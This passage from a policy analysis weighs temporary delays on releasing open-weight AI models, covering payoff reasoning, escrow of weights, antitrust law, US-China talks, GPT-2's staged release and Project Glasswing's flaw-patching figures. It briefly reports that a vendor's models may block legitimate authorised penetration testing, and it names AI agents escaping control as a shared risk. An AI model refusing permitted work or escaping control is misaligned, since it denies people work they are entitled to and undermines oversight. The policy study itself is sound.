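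The argument against keeping a delay in place is strong where an equal foreign model is already available or soon will be. American open developers were usually in this situation in late 2026, when their best model trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by months. An American waiting rule would have held back models weaker than one that criminals could already download.

Lambert's argument is much weaker for the first open model at a new level of capability, because users have no equivalent foreign model to download. Lambert also mainly argues against a ban or an indefinite delay. A 90-day wait that ended as soon as an equivalent model appeared abroad would do careful users far less harm.

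The ban Lambert feared had not been introduced by December. In August, the White House left open models out of its testing framework, which Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* read as a possible sign that the administration wanted more American open models. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) supports that choice on competitive grounds, warning that domestic rules penalising open weights would hand leadership in open models to other countries. A short delay for a few dangerous models would affect leadership much less than a general penalty, but a company might choose to publish elsewhere before that became clear.

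### The industry letter and Anthropic's position

In July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Its published list of signatories includes more than 200 organisations, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and Lambert's Interconnects AI. They argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since those models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders can't see. They ask governments to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms" and to avoid "premature restrictions" that drive innovation overseas.

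The letter doesn't discuss temporary delays, so signatories could accept a 90-day wait for a model that had failed a hacking test or call it a premature restriction. Some, such as OpenAI and Mistral, have voluntarily delayed releases. The opinion article in the Hindustan Times criticizes the letter for not specifying which weights are safe to release. The criticism is fair, because companies that agree on openness in general may disagree about a particular model. Many signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out computers to run them.

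Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company has never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Amodei wants mandatory tests for powerful models, open or closed. Such tests would delay only the models powerful enough to require them. He also wants governments to control exports of powerful chips and stop industrial-scale distillation.

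Critics see a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies both favoured closer scrutiny of open models. It also reported that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, was among those who warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to keep competitors out. OpenAI signed the industry letter two days later, which isn't necessarily a contradiction, since a company can oppose a ban and still want stricter tests for its rivals.

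Lambert also sees self-interest in Anthropic's campaign against distillation, and argues that a company with technology as powerful as Anthropic claims should be able to secure its own service. The charge seems reasonable, but a test could still be worth having. An outsider can judge a proposed rule by asking whether it would delay Anthropic's own releases as often as equally dangerous open ones.

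### Making a promise to wait credible

A developer could promise to wait 90 days or until a rival publishes an equal model, whichever comes first. OpenAI and Google already let their safety requirements depend partly on what other developers do, but this promise would specify exactly when the wait ends. A rival would gain less by publishing early because it would no longer have the full 90 days alone.

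Suppose the advantage of being first grows evenly over the 90 days, and the laboratory publishes its own model d days after the rival does. The rival then earns 2 + d/30, which is more than the 4 it would have earned by waiting only if d is greater than 60. So if the laboratory can respond within 60 days, the rival has no reason to go first, even if the two developers never face this choice again.

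To be ready to respond to a rival's release, the laboratory has to finish its safety tests early in the wait. It also has to define precisely what counts as an equal model, because otherwise any announcement by a rival could become an excuse to publish. A preview like Alibaba's shouldn't count until people can download the weights, and a model that matches the laboratory's only on general benchmarks shouldn't count.

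A more serious weakness of a conditional promise is that the least careful developer decides when everyone publishes. That is tolerable if an equal model really has come out, because further delay would protect few people. It would be much worse if the laboratory's model were slightly better than the rival's or could run on much cheaper hardware.

A laboratory loses less by waiting if it offers hosted access in the meantime. If it keeps most of its users that way, the rival also gains less by publishing first. Suppose hosted access reduces the transfer in the payoff table from the waiting developer to the early publisher from 3 units to 1. The early publisher then earns 3, less than the 4 it would have earned by waiting. If the rival publishes anyway, the laboratory still does slightly better by following, earning 2 instead of 1. Moonshot ran short of computing capacity after launching K3,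 which would have limited this advantage in a longer wait.

Outside auditors can address a developer's suspicion that a rival is cheating on a delay. An auditor could run the same worst-case fine-tuning test on both developers' models and tell each developer only that the other's model had crossed the threshold and would be held back until a certain date. Neither would have to show its rival any scores or training methods. But the auditor needs access to both models, which increases the risk of a leak. An auditor that one developer pays and can dismiss wouldn't reassure the other.

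The opposite problem is that a temporary wait may become permanent. To prevent this, the laboratory could give an encrypted copy of the weights to a trustee, with instructions to publish it on a set date. Several trustees could each hold part of the key, so that no single one could release the file early. Hospitals and small firms could then plan around the date, and rivals would know that the laboratory wasn't using safety as an excuse to keep its best model for paying customers.

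The deposit can't stop the laboratory from publishing early, because the laboratory still has its own copy. The deposit also creates a danger if a late test finds that the model can do much more harm than expected. The trustees would then need the power to postpone release, but the laboratory shouldn't be able to use that power whenever it likes. A fair arrangement might allow one extension of fixed length, and only if an outside evaluator confirmed the finding.

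To discourage early release, each developer could also deposit money that it would lose by publishing before the date. In the payoff table, a deposit worth more than 1 unit is enough to make the laboratory wait if its rival waits, but it would take more than 3 units to make the laboratory wait even after the rival has published. The smaller deposit is better because it removes the reason to go first without forcing the laboratory to keep waiting for little benefit. The developers would have to agree on who holds the money and who decides that a release was early, and such an agreement raises a legal problem.

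### Joint waiting and antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Two developers that agree to keep their models off the market for 90 days are limiting what customers can get, as a cartel does to keep prices high. If they told each other their release dates, they would also be sharing commercially sensitive information.

The suspicion has some basis. Both developers in the payoff table earn more when they wait together, and two companies that sold hosted access might agree to a wait longer than any defender needed. A court would have to decide whether they were protecting hospitals, their own revenue, or both.

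Legal uncertainty can discourage cooperation that would probably be legal. According to Just Security, the rules are not clear enough for company lawyers to let technical researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security problems. Small startups may find it even harder to cooperate because they can't spare as many people for legal reviews. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have called for government action for years. An agreement to delay a product would face greater legal doubts, since it is much harder to defend than sharing a warning about an attack.

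Each developer could avoid an agreement by announcing its own policy and letting others copy it. It could even make its promise conditional on what rivals do, since that requires no reply from them. However, courts can sometimes infer an agreement from conduct and communications, so developers would have to be careful about what they said to each other. Alternatively, the government could set the waiting period itself, which would remove the need for a private agreement. Companies could also agree on narrow public terms, such as a maximum of 90 days, a published hacking test and no discussion of prices, and ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object.

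The Manhattan Institute proposes giving AI companies antitrust protection that would cover cooperation on safety, in return for scheduled open releases of independently evaluated models. It argues that many developers build on Chinese models because American open releases are occasional and voluntary, so developers can't plan around the next one. The leading closed laboratories don't openly release even their older models, partly because they fear distillation.

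The trade could help sustain a delay because a company that published before its model passed the evaluation would presumably risk losing the protection. If the protection were worth more than 1 unit in the payoff table, that risk would be enough to make the company wait while its rival waited. The schedule would also keep users from waiting indefinitely.

But the trade mainly addresses companies that publish too late or not at all. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic want legal room to cooperate, so they would have a reason to accept. A developer that already publishes its best models and has little interest in cooperating would gain less from the legal protection, and it is more likely to publish early. A Chinese laboratory would have no reason to join, and could use the schedule to publish its own model the week before an American one was due. The evaluation would also need a deadline, or the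 schedule would not be predictable.

### Agreement between governments

If binding developers in every country requires an international agreement, the obvious place to start is the dialogue between the United States and China. As of early December 2026, public accounts of that dialogue did not mention open weights.

At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That came closest to the subject of waiting periods, but Bessent did not propose a delay. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* listed the risks both countries share as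 attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons, AI agents that escape control, military use and mass surveillance.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump called minimal safeguards positive, but when reporters asked what they would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. In a speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city, Trump also rejected any form of "globalist" regulation of AI, Interfax-Ukraine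 reported.

A pact on open weights would need a shared definition of a dangerous model, and the two leaders have not begun to discuss one. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A common delay would be more modest than a treaty limiting what either country could build. Each government would require its own developers to wait the same number of days after a model crossed the same threshold, and could check compliance by looking at what the other's companies had published. Unpublished models would be harder to check, but keeping a model private would not break the rule.

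The two countries might also arrive at similar rules without signing anything. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, Cheung and Wang (2026) see China moving towards free release of basic models, security review of the most advanced, and domestic use only for the most sensitive. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, Chinese officials and leading developers discussed options in July that went as far as barring public release. If Beijing made its strongest models wait for review, an American delay would no longer give Chinese developers such an easy advantage, and Lambert's objection would be much weaker.

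China has strong reasons not to go that far. Cheung and Wang describe its support for open weights as a deliberate response to a shortage of computing power. Leading Chinese AI founders estimate that the shortage leaves the country roughly two years behind the United States. Open release also gives Chinese chipmakers models to design for. According to the Atlantic Council, on 17 July Xi urged other countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI and welcomed a new 29-country AI organisation based in Shanghai. The October draft would impose no wait on most open releases.

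Countries that depend on these models would have little say in a pact between Washington and Beijing. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by CNAS in October, treats the Chinese draft as a possible shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models and considers the implications for these countries' AI sovereignty. A government that has built a national language model on Qwen can cope with a 90-day delay if it knows the release date. It is much worse off if the next version never comes. A Lawfare article compares open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that China supplied to poorer countries, where early access led to dependence. Ethiopia needed years, and a second Chinese supplier, to recover some bargaining power over its network.

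A tighter supply would encourage some of these countries to train their own models. Japan, India, Germany and South Korea are all trying to build frontier models from scratch, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*. If any of them published the weights, everyone else could download those models too. An agreement between the United States and China might hold for a year or two while their developers led the field, but it would need more members as soon as a laboratory in one of these countries caught up.

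## Checking whether a delay achieved anything

Developers and governments would accept a wait more readily if somebody could show that an earlier one had helped. Suppose the laboratory with the flaw-finding model has waited 90 days and then published the weights. To judge the wait, an outsider would need to know:

- when others reached the same capability, because a wait protects few people after that
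- what defenders did with the time, counted in fixes that hospitals have installed
- what misuse followed the release
- what legitimate users lost while they waited.

Commey recommends recording four dates for every model: when it was announced, when hosted access began, when the weights were published, and when each group could actually use it. Commey warns that without these records, nobody can tell a real head start from "privileged access that never became protection".

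### Why the comparison with no delay is hard

The effect of a delay is hard to measure because nobody can release the same model both immediately and after 90 days to compare the results, and attacks that the delay prevented leave no record. If few attacks follow a delayed release, defenders may have used the time well, or the model may never have been dangerous enough to need a delay.

Comparing delayed models with undelayed ones doesn't reliably show whether delays work, because developers tend to delay the models they consider most dangerous. More misuse could follow delayed releases even if every delay helped. A delay can also change what rivals do. When a laboratory announces that it has a model too dangerous to publish, others learn that such a model is possible and may hurry to build one.

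A real benefit may also be too small to detect. Suppose criminals break into about 40 hospitals in a typical quarter, and the delay prevents four break-ins in the next one. If the break-ins are independent of each other, chance alone will change the count by six or more from one quarter to the next about half the time.

The laboratory could get a better comparison by admitting defenders in groups. If more hospitals qualify for early access than it can support, it could draw lots to decide which go first, then compare how quickly the two groups fix their systems. This would measure how much early access helps defenders, but not how many attacks the wait prevented. It would probably understate the help, because when a software supplier makes a fix for one hospital, the fix also protects hospitals in the other group.

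### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and published it in four sizes: 124 million parameters that month, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes this staged release as a way to allow time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. In August, OpenAI said it planned to publish the largest version within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

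GPT-2's staged release produced some useful evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its writing out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI said the small final increase made it more inclined to publish the largest version. However, the comparison was with a version it had published three months earlier, and a developer can always make the last increase look small by releasing in stages.

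In August 2019 two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original about two and a half months later, so anyone could download the copy for more than a quarter of OpenAI's nine-month wait.

When the delay ended, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", according to The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019). Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) reports that OpenAI also found that people could fine-tune GPT-2 for misuse. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because readers often can't tell that a machine wrote a fake review or news story, so some misuse may have gone unnoticed. Still, the Brown copy had been public since August without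 any obvious wave of abuse, which suggests that the model was not very dangerous and that the delay had little harm to prevent.

GPT-2 is a poor guide to the flaw-finding model because it could write a plausible paragraph but couldn't break into a network. Defenders had no software to patch, so the delay was mainly useful for research. Two graduates could also afford to copy GPT-2, which would not be true of a leading model today. OpenAI did say in advance what might stop the release, which few developers do even now.

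### What Project Glasswing found

A better test of what defenders do with extra time began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview on their own software, and Anthropic used it to scan open-source software. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source work and depend on reports from Anthropic and its partners for the rest.

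By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that only 33 organisations supplied this data. It reports more than 9,300 patches released so far, against about 135,000 flaws, a total that includes those Anthropic itself found in open-source software. That is about seven patches for every 100 flaws, though one patch can fix several flaws and only about a quarter of the flaws were high or critical.

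Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because most partners did not answer its survey. That estimate may be too high, since organisations with good results are probably more likely to answer.

The open-source figures are easier to follow over time. Anthropic (2026) updates them on a public dashboard, and Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives the counts from May.

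| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by the maintainers | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, the maintainers, who are often volunteers, received 3,491 more reports and patched 532 more flaws. The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

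VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings. VulnCheck, a security company, took the 217 from Anthropic's ledger, which reveals each flaw's details only when its disclosure period closes. This probably explains much of the difference from the dashboard's 629. Comparing fixes with the total is also unfair to the maintainers, who haven't been told about most of the findings. But even by the dashboard's higher figure, people are fixing flaws far more slowly than the model finds them.

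### How fast the fixes came

In May, Anthropic said that a high- or critical-severity flaw took two weeks on average to patch. By then, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The average presumably covers just those 75, which would tend to be the quickest to fix.

The dashboard allows a rough check on Commey's illustrative assumption that defenders need just under five months on average. By 2 November, maintainers working at that speed would have fixed at least two-thirds of the flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for those early reports, they would cover only 39% of them. The true speed may be somewhat higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some reports are duplicates or mistakes that need no patch. But Anthropic counts a patch when the maintainers release it, and users may take months to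 install it. For volunteer-run software, Commey's odds for a short defender window look too optimistic.

The delay comes mostly from a shortage of people. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Maintainers also have to sort good reports from bad ones. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer open-source scanner did not describe security flaws.

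The model's severity ratings were also unreliable. Help Net Security looked at 27 flaws listed in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. Mythos Preview had rated eight of them critical, and later reviews upheld one of those ratings. One rating didn't take into account that an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A hospital that fixed flaws in the order the model ranked them would have spent its first weeks mostly on flaws that weren't critical.

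Companies patch flaws faster when they can fix the code themselves. In the three weeks after Anthropic began selling a scanning tool based on Opus 4.7, a weaker model, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. A laboratory planning a defender window should therefore favour organisations that can change the code they scan, and pay for reviewers where volunteers maintain the code. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in August, more than four months after the programme began (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

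### Misuse, rivals and lost access

VulnCheck counted 442 entries in the CVE catalogue credited to Anthropic by 9 November and found that attackers had exploited two of them. It concluded that the danger had been overstated. But the low number of exploited flaws could also mean that the programme worked, and that users installed fixes before attackers noticed the flaws. The count also excludes flaws that remain unpatched and unpublished, which a criminal with a similar model would look for.

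There is also disagreement about how much the programme withheld from attackers. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026), a security expert's blog post, denies that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws and criticises Anthropic for not releasing details. Anthropic says that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws. Mythos Preview's advantage is clearer in building attacks. In Anthropic's test on known Firefox crashes, it produced a working attack in 181 of 250 attempts, while Opus 4.6 managed two. But Anthropic had switched off some of Firefox's defences, and nobody outside the company has repeated the test.

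When comparable skill appeared elsewhere depends on whether closed models count or only open ones. Among closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which also made a large jump in hacking ability, came out the same month Glasswing began. Among open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro may have matched Mythos Preview when its weights came out in November, seven months after the programme's launch, but nobody can tell until someone tests both models under the same conditions. In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

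The delay left people outside the programme without access. The first group of partners included few from healthcare, power or water. Eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations, some from these industries. By October it had replaced the programme with three tiers of access, and individuals could apply only for the most restricted one. Anthropic warns in a customer guide that its models may block legitimate work, such as authorised attempts to break into a client's network, unless the user has joined one of the tiers. The effect of this lost access would be much easier to judge if Anthropic published how many applicants it turned down and how long the others waited.

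Anthropic never planned to publish the weights of Mythos Preview, so Glasswing tests a defender window rather than an open release. If Anthropic published the model while 4,460 reported flaws were still unpatched, anyone with the hardware to run it could use it to search for them.

### A checklist for the next delay

A developer should publish the figures in the middle column before the wait starts, so that it can't choose its measures of success afterwards. A regulator could require every developer to use the same form.

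| Subject | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models | The best model people can already download, its score on the same test, and when an equal is likely | The date an equal appeared, and who could use it |
| Defenders | How many organisations have access, what they protect, and the share of serious flaws they aim to fix | Flaws confirmed, reported and patched, and how many systems have the patches |
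| Misuse | The kinds of attack to watch for, and how common they already are | Known attacks that used the model, including through stolen or illicit access |
| Legitimate users | Who must wait, and how they can apply for early access | Applications refused, time to approval, and legitimate requests blocked |
| Decision | The planned release date, and the results that would change it | The decision, the reasons, and what changed during the wait |

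The developer should report again about six months after release, because most misuse can only happen once people have the weights. It should also give the median time to fix a flaw, counting unfixed flaws as still open. If fewer than half of the flaws have been fixed, the median can't be calculated yet, and the developer should say so instead of averaging only the flaws already fixed.

The counts should also use the same definitions throughout. *About this dashboard* (2026) notes that three of Anthropic's November totals were lower than October's. Corrections are normal, but outsiders need the old figures to follow them. For each flaw in its ledger, Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint that reveals nothing by itself but lets anyone check later that the details haven't changed. A laboratory could usefully do the same with test results that are too dangerous to publish during the wait.

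Some signs suggest that a delay has become a formality:

- The developer fixed the release date before testing began, and no result could move it.
- The developer reports how many flaws its partners found but not how many they fixed.
- Nobody reopened the decision after an important change. Commey's examples are new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, and a failure to deploy promised protections.
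- The developer extends the wait without naming the work that remains, while it continues to sell hosted access.
- Every model waits for about the same time, whatever the tests found.
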